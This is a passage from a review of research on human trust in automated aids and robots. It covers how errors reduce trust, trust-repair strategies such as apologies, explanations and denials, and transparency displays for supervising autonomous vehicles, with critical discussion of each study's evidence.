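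The imbalance need not be a bias. An ideal learner who expects an aid to be right 80% of the time should lower her estimate four times as much after an error as she raises it after a success, because the error is more surprising. Participants also still trusted the good aids despite the imbalance. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid, so participants had ranked the aids correctly from experience alone.

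Other differences in the table are harder to defend as rational. Trust fell more after an error when the final answer was wrong (5.0 points) than when the participant had kept to a correct first choice (3.7), although the recommendation was equally wrong in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. However, participants who ended with the wrong answer had given up a correct one on the aid's advice, so some of the extra loss of trust may be a reaction to being misled.

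If errors on easy cases are especially damaging, an error should also do more damage when the participant had first chosen correctly by herself. Among trials that ended in a wrong answer, it did slightly more damage (5.0 points against 4.2), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). A correct first choice is only a rough sign that a picture was easy, since a guess is right half the time. Madhavan and colleagues controlled difficulty directly, so their evidence is better.

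### Severe errors and late ones

Equally frequent errors can differ greatly in their potential consequences. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) gave 364 people the role of either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. Each person saw a simulated AI classifier label 14 images. For most participants, it made one error, labelling something harmless as dangerous. For a comparison group, it made none. The error was severe or mild, according to ratings by a separate group of 117 people, and it came on the first image, on the last or at a random point.

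Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5, averaging 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 for a mild error in the same position. One participant commented that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Some people who saw an error on the first image said their opinion of the classifier improved as it got the rest right.

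A late error may lower trust more partly because people rate their trust immediately afterwards. Participants who saw the error first had watched 13 correct answers before giving a rating, but those who saw it last were not asked again after 13 more correct answers. The experiment therefore can't show that a late error does more lasting damage. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, severity and timing each still had an effect, but the evidence that severe errors were especially harmful at the end became weaker (p = .08). Earlier studies of robots also conflict on timing. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which failures at the end of a task harmed trust most, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors did more harm at the beginning.

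Freel and colleagues also conclude that people are less forgiving in a military setting. A severe error on the last image lowered trust there by a statistically significant 0.85 points compared with no error. Among social media moderators, the drop was 0.55 points and was not significant. But the setting made no significant difference in the overall analysis, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. The drop may really be larger in military work, or the groups may have been too small to detect the effect reliably in both settings.

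A severe error may justify some loss of trust because of the harm it could do, but it isn't necessarily a sign that the system will make more. Freel and colleagues measured only trust, so their experiment can't show whether participants would later have rejected correct answers.

### Algorithm aversion

Many researchers outside human factors call this reaction algorithm aversion, a phrase Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized in 2015. Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do, and could tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human, often themselves. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

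The finding resembles the one in which 81% of students turned down a superior contrast detector, and later work has qualified it in similar ways. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, which fits the idea that people want some control over the result. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, so this is compatible with the original finding. As with the contrast detector, people may start with high expectations and lose confidence when they see errors.

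Apparent aversion to algorithms may also partly be a preference for one's own judgement over anyone else's. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were biased towards relying on themselves in the 2002 soldier-detection experiments. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often rejected good advice from both.

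## Explanations given after a failure

The students in the soldier-detection study heard why their aid might err before it made any particular error. Designers can also program a machine to try to repair trust after it fails, for instance by apologising or naming the cause. *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the field, dates the first discussion of trust repair in robotics to 2015. Most experiments since then have used real or simulated robots.

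According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers expect an apology to encourage people to forgive and an explanation to inform them. A denial shifts the blame to something other than the robot, and with a promise, the robot tells people to expect better next time.

In practice the responses overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology, including an explanation, a promise and an offer of repair.

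### Acknowledging a failure and naming its cause

The puzzle-robot experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues compared silence after a failure with two kinds of response. Fifty-four people each solved six Tangram puzzles, in which seven flat pieces fill an outline such as a rocket or a turtle. A one-armed robot placed four of the pieces and the participant placed three. The robot worked properly on the first puzzle and failed on the second, fourth and sixth. When it failed, it froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or didn't close its gripper and carried on as if it had picked the piece up.

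Each participant experienced three failures, and the robot responded differently to each. After one, it said nothing. After another, it vaguely acknowledged the failure, apologised and asked for help. After the other, it explained the cause, apologised and, unless the failure was a freeze, made a correction. Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed from 1 to 7.

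Average trust was 6.66 before any failure and 5.69 after the first. The table shows how much each response raised or lowered trust compared with silence, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. The estimates are on the model's underlying scale, where a silent failed grasp scored 4.99 lower than a silent freeze.

| Failure | Vague acknowledgement | Cause named |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed grasp** | +2.70 | +3.73 |
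| **Wrong placement** | +1.88 | +2.49 |
| **Freeze** | −0.97 | −0.42 |

Both responses were better than silence after the failed grasp and the wrong placement (p < .001 in each case), but neither made a significant difference after a freeze.

Naming the cause did not do significantly better than the vague acknowledgement for any type of failure. The estimates tend to favour naming the cause, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest advantage, but any advantage could come from the correction. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lane and others in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. Both responses did better than silence, but that could be because both included an apology.

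The freeze comes closest to testing an explanation without a correction, because there was nothing to fix. The robot said that it had frozen "due to some technical issues" and apologised, and trust did not improve. This is weak evidence against explanations, since "technical issues" hardly identifies a cause and many participants had seen the pause as harmless, with one describing it as "more like a 'processing time'". Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that announcing a failure people would otherwise have tolerated may even reduce trust. Their estimates point in that direction, but confirming the effect would need a larger experiment.

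Silence may have looked especially bad in this study because the experimenters had told participants that the robot could detect some of its mistakes and would try to correct any it fully detected. A robot that said nothing therefore seemed to have made a mistake and failed to notice it. Its silence also left people unsure whether the mistake was theirs or the robot's. One participant said that a misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Even a vague acknowledgement made clear that the robot was at fault and let the participant know to check the puzzle, which is useful whether or not it counts as an explanation.

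Other work suggests that explaining the cause matters more. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite LeMasurier and others, who found in 2024 that detailed, specific explanations of a robot's failure did more for trust than generic acknowledgements. An experiment that kept the apology and the correction the same, and varied only whether the robot named the cause, would help show how much naming the cause matters.

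### Separating the reason from the regret

In the 2021 experiment *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues had participants carry out a task resembling a first-person shooter game with a robotic agent, which failed to detect an approaching enemy. The agent then explained the failure, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and it recovered more when the agent also explained the failure.

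The explanation restored no trust without the regret, so not knowing the cause was probably not the main reason people lost trust. The result suggests that an explanation strengthens an apology but can't replace one, at least after an error that would have put a real soldier in danger.

*When Robots Say No* tested the effect of giving a reason without an apology or correction. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, and halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. In both groups, the robot returned after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was the same.

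On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who got no real reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who did. By the end of the game, it had risen to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it. The reason made little difference to the initial drop but was followed by a fuller recovery. Scores on a longer questionnaire, which players answered before and after the game, fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the two groups differed by only about half a point, so the evidence that the explanation helped comes mainly from the single question players answered during the game.

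A refusal also differs from an error because the robot chooses it. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared errors with choices in a simulated military mission. A human or robot partner led the way and warned of danger. When the participant ran into a hazard anyway, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining an error repaired the participant's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice repaired only the view of its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

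In the firefighting game, however, ratings of the robot's integrity rose among players who heard its reason. The difference may be due to what the reasons revealed. Most people would approve of a robot that leaves them to rescue a bystander, but they may not approve of one that puts them in danger to save time. An honest explanation can give people good grounds to trust a robot less.

### Recovery without an explanation

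Trust can recover after a failure even when nobody explains the cause. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot delivered foam bricks for a wall in one task and reported how many bricks were left in storage in the other. After a planned failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

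In the delivery task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after a success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology. The robot regained 44% of the lost trust without saying what went wrong. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and then rose to 61.8, a recovery of 38%. No participants saw the failure without the apology, so some of the recovery may have come from answering the same questions a little later.

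After the apology in the delivery task, participants' ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, while their ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. People seem to have warmed to the robot while still doubting that it would do the job. Even the smaller rise is hard to justify, since the apology contained no evidence about the robot's competence.

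A run of correct performance can also restore trust. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a large language model's answers to 20 trivia questions and introduced an error on the third. Participants received confidence scores, an explanation of the system's capabilities, or a way to give feedback. Trust dropped at once and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The recovery was the same for all three strategies.

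Every participant received one of the three strategies, so there was no control group. The result is consistent with all three helping equally, but also with none of them helping and the later correct answers alone producing it. The explanation was also a general one that did not explain the failure.

Participants' trust in the model recovered far more slowly than their ratings of its answers' reliability. Some expressed lasting distrust of the model even though they could see that its later answers were good. A model that made one early error in 20 answers would still be 95% accurate on this set, so people who stayed that wary might have rejected answers they should have accepted. The study doesn't show whether they would have, because Martell and colleagues asked about trust and reliability and didn't give participants their own answers to defend.

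### Keeping trust and regaining it

A response to a failure might prevent a person from losing trust without helping someone who has already lost it. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimated the two effects separately. Their participants played hospital workers delivering medicines to patients' rooms. For each of 60 deliveries, they could steer a robot by remote control or send it on its own, in which case it succeeded 75% of the time.

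After a failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. A short explanation named a cause, such as mixed-up room numbers. A long explanation also said what was being done about it. In one version, the robot said a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a staff member had cleaned the lens. In the third kind, the robot apologised and promised to do better. In the fourth, it denied making a mistake and blamed something else, such as the room information it had received.

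The researchers used a hidden Markov model to infer participants' trust, which can't be observed directly, from their choices. The model has two levels of trust, high and low. A participant's trust affects how likely she is to send the robot, and it can switch after each delivery, with a probability that depends on what just happened. If she sends the robot ten times in a row and then steers it herself for several deliveries after a failure, the researchers can infer that her trust probably dropped at that failure. A computer finds the probabilities that best fit all the recorded choices.

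According to the model, people with high trust sent the robot on all deliveries to a single room and 91% of deliveries to several rooms. People with low trust sent it on 51% of single-room deliveries and 46% of the others. The next table gives the probabilities for trust itself.

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful delivery** | 100% | 21% |
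| **Failure, short explanation** | 83% | 0% |
| **Failure, long explanation** | 74% | 10% |
| **Failure, apology and promise** | 67% | 4% |
| **Failure, denial** | 88% | 0% |

Long explanations restored lost trust more often than any other message, while denials were best at preserving it. But a successful delivery restored trust twice as often as a long explanation did. The long explanations also included word that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it. Short explanations, which gave only a cause, restored no trust, so the repair may have mattered more than the cause, as with the puzzle robot.

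The message that best restores trust need not produce the most trust overall. For a person who always sent the robot, these probabilities imply that trust would be high 84% of the time if the robot followed every failure with a denial, 79% with a short explanation, 74% with a long one, and 67% with an apology and promise. A designer who wanted only to keep trust high would choose the denial, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against this when the robot is at fault.

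These numbers are rough, because they come from only 16 people. Even if all of them had sent the robot every time, there would have been about 240 failures to divide among four messages and two levels of trust. A message followed every failure, so the experiment can't show that any message worked better than none.

Other evidence on denial is mixed. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that a denial, a promise and a justification of the mistake all worked. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction), suggest a possible reason, which is that a denial needs some doubt about what happened, and most experiments make the robot's mistake obvious. A denial is unlikely to persuade someone who has just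 watched a robot drop a package. In the hospital game, however, participants learned of a failure from a system administrator, so they might well have believed a robot that said nobody had been there to receive the delivery.

### When failures repeat

Most real systems fail more than once. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, studied a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes and followed them with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. The experiment had 240 participants, according to a University of Michigan School of Information news item, *Robot* (2023). After three mistakes, no response had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Denials did worst, while apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well. These three responses restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity.

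Full recovery of trust would have been hard to justify, though Esterwood and Robert present its absence as a limit on trust repair. Someone who has seen a robot make three mistakes has good reason to think it less capable than she first thought. If each mistake was explained and the robot then failed again, the explanations had evidently not led to a fix. People who trusted the robot's intentions again but still doubted its ability may have judged it quite accurately.

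A promise is especially risky if the robot can't keep it. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two experiments from 2023 with seemingly conflicting results. Karli and others found that a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. Nesset and others found that when a robot failed again after making a promise, trust fell further than if it had said nothing. Both results make sense if people take a promise as information about future performance, which raises their expectations and makes the next failure more surprising. An explanation that ends with "this won't happen again", as one in the hospital game did, carries the same risk.

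Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether three failures of the same type bother people less than three of different types, as the research on predictable faults would suggest. Eighteen participants saw one type of failure repeatedly and 36 saw all three types. The difference in trust between the groups was not statistically significant. After the second failure, people who had seen two different types rated the robot as less intelligent, but that difference had disappeared by the third. Only six people were assigned to each repeated failure, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

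The robot's response to one failure did affect reactions to the next. Adjusting for their previous ratings, participants rated the robot's intelligence lower after the next failure if it had named the cause of the previous one than if it had stayed silent. Trust ratings showed no such drop. Participants may have expected a robot that understood its mistake not to make another, or the explanation may have temporarily raised the earlier intelligence rating.

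Verbal responses may be less effective as failures accumulate. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly broke people's trust, and compensation was the most effective response. Like a correction, compensation gives people something of practical value.

### How consistent the results are

Esterwood and Robert (2022) screened 566 search results and reviewed 22 studies of robots. Explanations repaired trust in one study and failed in five. Apologies repaired trust in three, failed in two and damaged it in one. Denials and promises each worked in one study and failed in another. A further study found that explanations were less effective after more severe failures.

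Three years later, the same researchers reached a more favourable view of explanations. Their meta-analysis, described in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each repair strategy with no repair attempt. Apologies and explanations were the most effective. The overall effect was statistically significant but, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

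The two findings about explanations are compatible because small experiments usually miss small effects. Suppose an explanation raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally considered a small effect. An experiment in which 50 people hear the explanation and 50 hear nothing has about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant difference. A reviewer who counts how many such experiments found a significant difference would find that most did not, even though pooling their data would reveal the effect.

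A small average could also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* lists timing, severity, the type and number of failures, people's attitudes and how human the robot seems as possible reasons for the mixed results. Researchers have tested few of these thoroughly. For example, of two studies on whether the timing of an explanation matters, the one with 39 participants found that it did and the one with 18 found that it didn't. According to *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), researchers keep adding studies of new strategies, robots and settings with little theory to predict the outcomes. With so many possible conditions and such small samples, researchers can easily find a plausible reason for almost any result after the fact.

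Responding to an obvious failure probably does a little more for trust than silence in most cases. There is only weak evidence that naming the cause adds much to an apology and a correction.

### Whether the machine deserved the trust

Trust-repair researchers still count a response as successful whenever trust goes up, however badly the system works. For example, in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether a joke in the apology helps a warehouse robot regain trust after an error. They will measure trust, its recovery and people's intention to use the robot again, but these measures would not show whether people know when to use it.

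In most of these experiments, the researchers also decide in advance how often the robot will fail. A robot that explains itself is therefore no more reliable than one that stays silent, so if people trust it more, they can't be responding to a difference in reliability. The puzzle robot is a partial exception, because when it noticed and fixed its mistakes, it saved the participant work and deserved some extra trust.

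In the hospital game, restored trust can lead to worse decisions. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully on its own, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 whenever they steered it themselves. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half of what steering earned. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. The experimenters had told participants to maximise their score, and by that measure they should never have sent the robot alone, so a message that restored trust encouraged a worse choice. Participants may still have had a sensible reason to send it, since this saved them effort and they received the same $12 whatever they scored.

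Giving reasons in the soldier-detection study also led people to rely more on bad aids as well as good ones. Some explanations of failure may be worse, because the most reassuring cause may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from the route a person had given it. Blaming outside factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A company that chose its explanations by their effect on trust would therefore tend to blame circumstances, and its customers would learn little about when its robots were likely to fail.

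Trust ratings and behaviour can diverge here, as in other research on trust. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* found that people in a game behaved more trustingly towards a robot with a modern synthetic voice than towards one with the default robot voice, but reported the opposite in a questionnaire.

A better test would give participants a cause for the failure that applies to only some later tasks. For instance, an experimenter could explain that a robot's gripper slips on small pieces, then record whether participants check the robot's work only when it handles small pieces. If they checked everything or nothing, the explanation would have changed their trust without helping them judge when to rely on the robot.

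Some research examines what people can do with an explanation. In 2021, Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova asked people without robotics expertise to work out why a robot had failed and how to fix the problem. Explanations that described the context of the failure and the robot's earlier actions helped them most. This shows that explaining a failure can improve what people understand as well as how they feel, but it doesn't show that they would go on to rely on the robot appropriately.

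## Displays that show operators the system's state, reasoning and uncertainty

The robots in the trust-repair experiments gave reasons only after they had failed. A display can give an operator similar information throughout a task, including before anything goes wrong. Military laboratories have done much of the research on these displays, because armed forces want one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once.

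### The agent transparency model

Many of the experiments follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed in 2014. An agent here is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence. The engineer Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The model sets out what an operator needs to know about the agent at each of these steps.

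Suppose a robot carrying supplies along a forest track turns off into the trees. At level 1, the display shows the robot's state, goal and plan, which is to reach the rally point by a new route. Level 2 adds the reasoning, which is that the track is blocked and the robot is putting time ahead of battery power. Level 3 adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. The robot should arrive ten minutes late with a third of its battery left, but it has poor information about how steep the new route is.

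*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes how seeing an agent's reasoning could improve an operator's decision. The agent reports that its plan satisfies three constraints, but the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, so she tells the agent to ignore it and plan again. If she had seen only the plan, she might not have realised that a better one was possible. The 2018 version of the model therefore also covers what people should tell the agent.

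A display need not include every level. Chen suggested that an operator in a hurry may need only the plan and its predicted outcome, according to a footnote in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency. Nobody had tested this at the time.

### A robotic squad member

The Army laboratory designed displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot much like the one in the forest. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested three versions on 45 students, 15 for each. All the students watched an icon of the robot move across a map, beside four symbols for its perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each symbol turned green, yellow or red during the mission. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw zones that could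 help or harm the robot, such as a red area where shelling was likely. The third group saw the same zones, with opacity indicating how certain the information was, and more symbols predicting the robot's condition at the end of the route.

When the experimenters asked why one of the robot's resources had dropped, students who saw only its current condition scored 31%. Those who also saw the zones scored 86%, and those with the full display scored 79%. The first group was almost certain to score lower, because its display didn't contain the answer. The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the four questions that Boyce and colleagues could fairly compare across all of them.

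Trust changed little. On one questionnaire, it rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among students who saw the zones without the predictions and fell slightly in the other two groups. Scores on another questionnaire moved in the same directions, but there the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The students had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment could not measure reliance.

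The 2018 paper describes a later experiment by Anthony Selkowitz and others, in which participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. The display now had a corner panel of symbols for the robot's plan, its main motive and the predicted result. Each participant used four versions of the display. Adding predictions to the plan and motive helped participants answer questions about why the robot was acting as it was and what would happen to it next. It also raised their trust without increasing the workload they reported. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

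Questions like these mostly test whether people have read and understood the display. An operator who knows why a robot left the track may still make a poor decision about whether to let it continue.

### Accepting or rejecting a plan

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) measured decisions directly in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from a program that recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the recommendation was wrong in three of every eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

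The simplest display gave only the plan. A fuller one added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, in text and a chart. The fullest also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The acceptance and rejection rates in the table come from Bhaskara's review, and the last column is calculated by applying them to five missions with good advice and three with bad.

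| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Wrong choices in 8 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan only** | 76% | 55% | 2.6 |
| **Plan and reasons** | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| **Plan, reasons and uncertainty** | 89% | 81% | 1.1 |

A student who accepted every recommendation would have made three wrong choices. The reasons helped students accept good advice and reject bad advice. The uncertainty information significantly helped them only to reject bad advice. Students took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and reported no more workload.

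Trust rose less consistently than performance. Students trusted the program's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, but their trust in its analysis of information stayed the same. The evidence here that students relied on the program appropriately comes from their choices rather than their trust ratings.

The benefit would probably be smaller with a better program. If the same rates held for a program that was right 90% of the time, students with the fullest display would choose wrongly on about 12% of missions, compared with 10% if they accepted every plan. At these rates, judging each plan beats accepting every plan only if the program is right less than about 88% of the time. People would probably accept more advice from a better program, but when errors are rare, wrongly rejecting even a small share of good advice can still cause more wrong choices than catching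 bad advice prevents.

The 2018 paper reports that in a replication by Kimberly Stowers and others, performance was again best with the fullest display, but decisions took longer. Bhaskara notes that an early account of the replication didn't report whether the performance differences were statistically significant. In that account, participants rated the display that showed uncertainty as the least usable.

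### Better decisions with less trust

Adding a little more detail to the reason for a recommendation can cancel the benefit of giving the reason. Julia Wright and others had participants guide a convoy with a program called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, such as "Dense Fog", and a third saw the reason and how old that information was.

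Participants who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. Those who saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who were given no reason. The age was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared. The group that saw only the reason gave the lowest ratings for both trust and usability, so a designer who relied on questionnaires would have rejected the best of the three displays.

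In a second experiment, participants could also see information about the proposed route. The reasons then helped little overall and seemed to hurt the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. A reason may be most useful when operators have no other way to check the advice.

### Errors in plain view

People may accept wrong advice even when a display reveals the error. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. For half the missions, bar graphs showed how the program had calculated each score. If the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph,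 so a careful student could see the mistake before accepting the advice.

The graphs led students to accept more of the good advice, decide faster, feel less burdened and trust the program more. But students did not reject more of the bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general. Overall accuracy improved because underreliance fell, while overreliance did not.

One likely reason is that people stop checking once a program has given them an answer. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students a similar task, sometimes with recommendations and sometimes with only the supporting information. Recommendations made students' choices faster and more accurate, but made them worse at telling whether the supporting information was correct. Removing the recommendations didn't solve the problem, because the extra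 information significantly improved choices only when it came with a recommendation. The extra information still raised trust and usability ratings and lowered workload.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could check the program's advice with a calculator, but incurred a small penalty for doing so. More transparency led them to check less often and did not change how accurate their decisions were. This saved them some effort, but an operator who checks less could be worse off if the display itself is wrong.

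### Does a confidence score help?

About half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each answer, and were told that this meant 90% or 60%. They accepted less advice when confidence was low, so they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and students who saw confidence levels did no better than those who didn't. They also didn't make better use of the graphs when confidence was low.

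Part of the reason is that 60% is still better than even odds in a choice between two vehicles. Such low confidence is a reason to check the advice, but a student who can't check should still accept it. A confidence score is more useful the better it separates right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier experiment on aircraft icing, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter found that confidence information did help pilots avoid following bad advice. Their system was right 89% of the time when confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low, so pilots could do better just by rejecting the low-confidence advice.

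### How far the results hold

Reviewers disagree about transparency's average effect on performance. Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023) found a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed, according to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg's *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025). Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

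The second result doesn't show that transparency has no effect, since an average of ten dissimilar studies can easily be uncertain. The first doesn't show that any particular display works, because Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about a program's algorithm all as transparency. The individual experiments suggest these forms differ a good deal. Showing people a system's reasons has usually helped them accept good advice. It also clearly helped them reject bad advice in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but made no difference to this in the 2024 experiment, whose paper also cites a 2021 study where it made them worse at it.

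Most participants have been students who had only just learned the task, but there is some evidence from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship's navigators on information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The 2024 paper counts this experiment among several with expert users, in settings including nuclear power and automated driving, that generally support transparency.

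Operators have rarely reported a higher workload when given more information, but it can slow them down. Decisions were slower in Stowers's replication, and Bhaskara describes a route-planning experiment in which people with more information spent longer at each checkpoint. Those who saw predictions as well as reasons also used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. An operator with several other urgent tasks has less time to read a display, and Bhaskara calls for experiments on whether the extra information still helps under time pressure and heavier workloads.

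### Lee and See's design advice

Long before most of these experiments, Lee and See recommended that displays show the automation's past performance and the intermediate results of its calculations, in a form operators can follow. Displays should also make clear the automation's purpose and the range of conditions it suits. They advised designers to simplify the automation where they can and train operators in how reliable it is. These recommendations aim for appropriate trust, even if that means operators trust the automation less.

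The RoboLeader result is a good argument for that aim, since the people who wrongly accepted advice least often reported the least trust. Showing intermediate results also has support, though mainly as a way to help people accept sound advice. The support for showing past performance comes from other work, such as the soldier-detection experiments in which a running score helped students decide whether to rely on an aid. The display experiments seldom varied range of use separately, so they provide little evidence about it.

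The most capable automation may use methods too complex for an operator to understand. Lee and See argue that a simpler, less capable system can sometimes produce better results, because people will know when to rely on it.

Suppose a complex program is right on 180 of 200 cases, and its operator can't tell which answers are wrong. If she follows all of them, she makes 20 errors. A simpler program is right on only 170, but she understands it well enough to catch half of its 30 errors, though she also rejects 5 correct answers. She again makes 20 errors. If she catches fewer than half, the complex program is the better choice. The argument for the simpler program therefore depends on how many more errors people catch when they understand it, and experiments have produced very different results.

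Pharmer and colleagues came close to testing the advice to simplify. In an earlier study, a program advised students how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. Its advice was right 87% of the time, but students followed it only 71% of the time. They usually followed advice to turn right and pass behind the other ship, which is the preferred maneuver under the rules of navigation, but were much more reluctant to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues made the program take the rules into account and told 72 new students that it did. Compliance and safety both improved.

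The program and the instructions changed together, however, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Advice that follows the rules more closely is nearer to what students already wanted to do, so they might have followed it without any explanation. The experiment also didn't test whether people would do better with a program that was less accurate but easier to understand. In their other experiment, Pharmer and colleagues added confidence ratings, which again brought no benefit.

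### Seeing the conditions for an error

Such a display could soften the effect of an error because the operator may have seen the conditions for it beforehand. If the display has warned that fog could slow a boat and the boat arrives late, she already has a probable cause and less reason to think that the program will fail in clear weather. The 2018 paper also suggests that showing uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable system, because operators learn that it can detect its own limits.

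By the same logic, an error without a warning should reduce trust more. Suppose a program is right on 90% of the answers it marks as confident and 60% of those it marks as unsure, with equal numbers of each. The operator thinks there is a 10% chance that it has broken down and is now right only half the time, however it marks its answers. An error on an unsure answer should raise her estimate of that chance only to about 12%, while an error on a confident answer should raise it to about 36%. If the program gave no confidence levels, any error should raise it to about 18%. While the program works normally, four-fifths of its errors will be on unsure answers, so the display should usually reduce the loss of trust after an error. The remaining errors should reduce trust more than they would have without the display.

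The 2024 paper describes a 2023 experiment in which participants learned how reliable a program was before each set of missions. They tended to reject too much good advice from the less reliable version. A more transparent display reduced this tendency and helped them reject that version's bad advice, but it did not stop them from accepting bad advice from the more reliable version.

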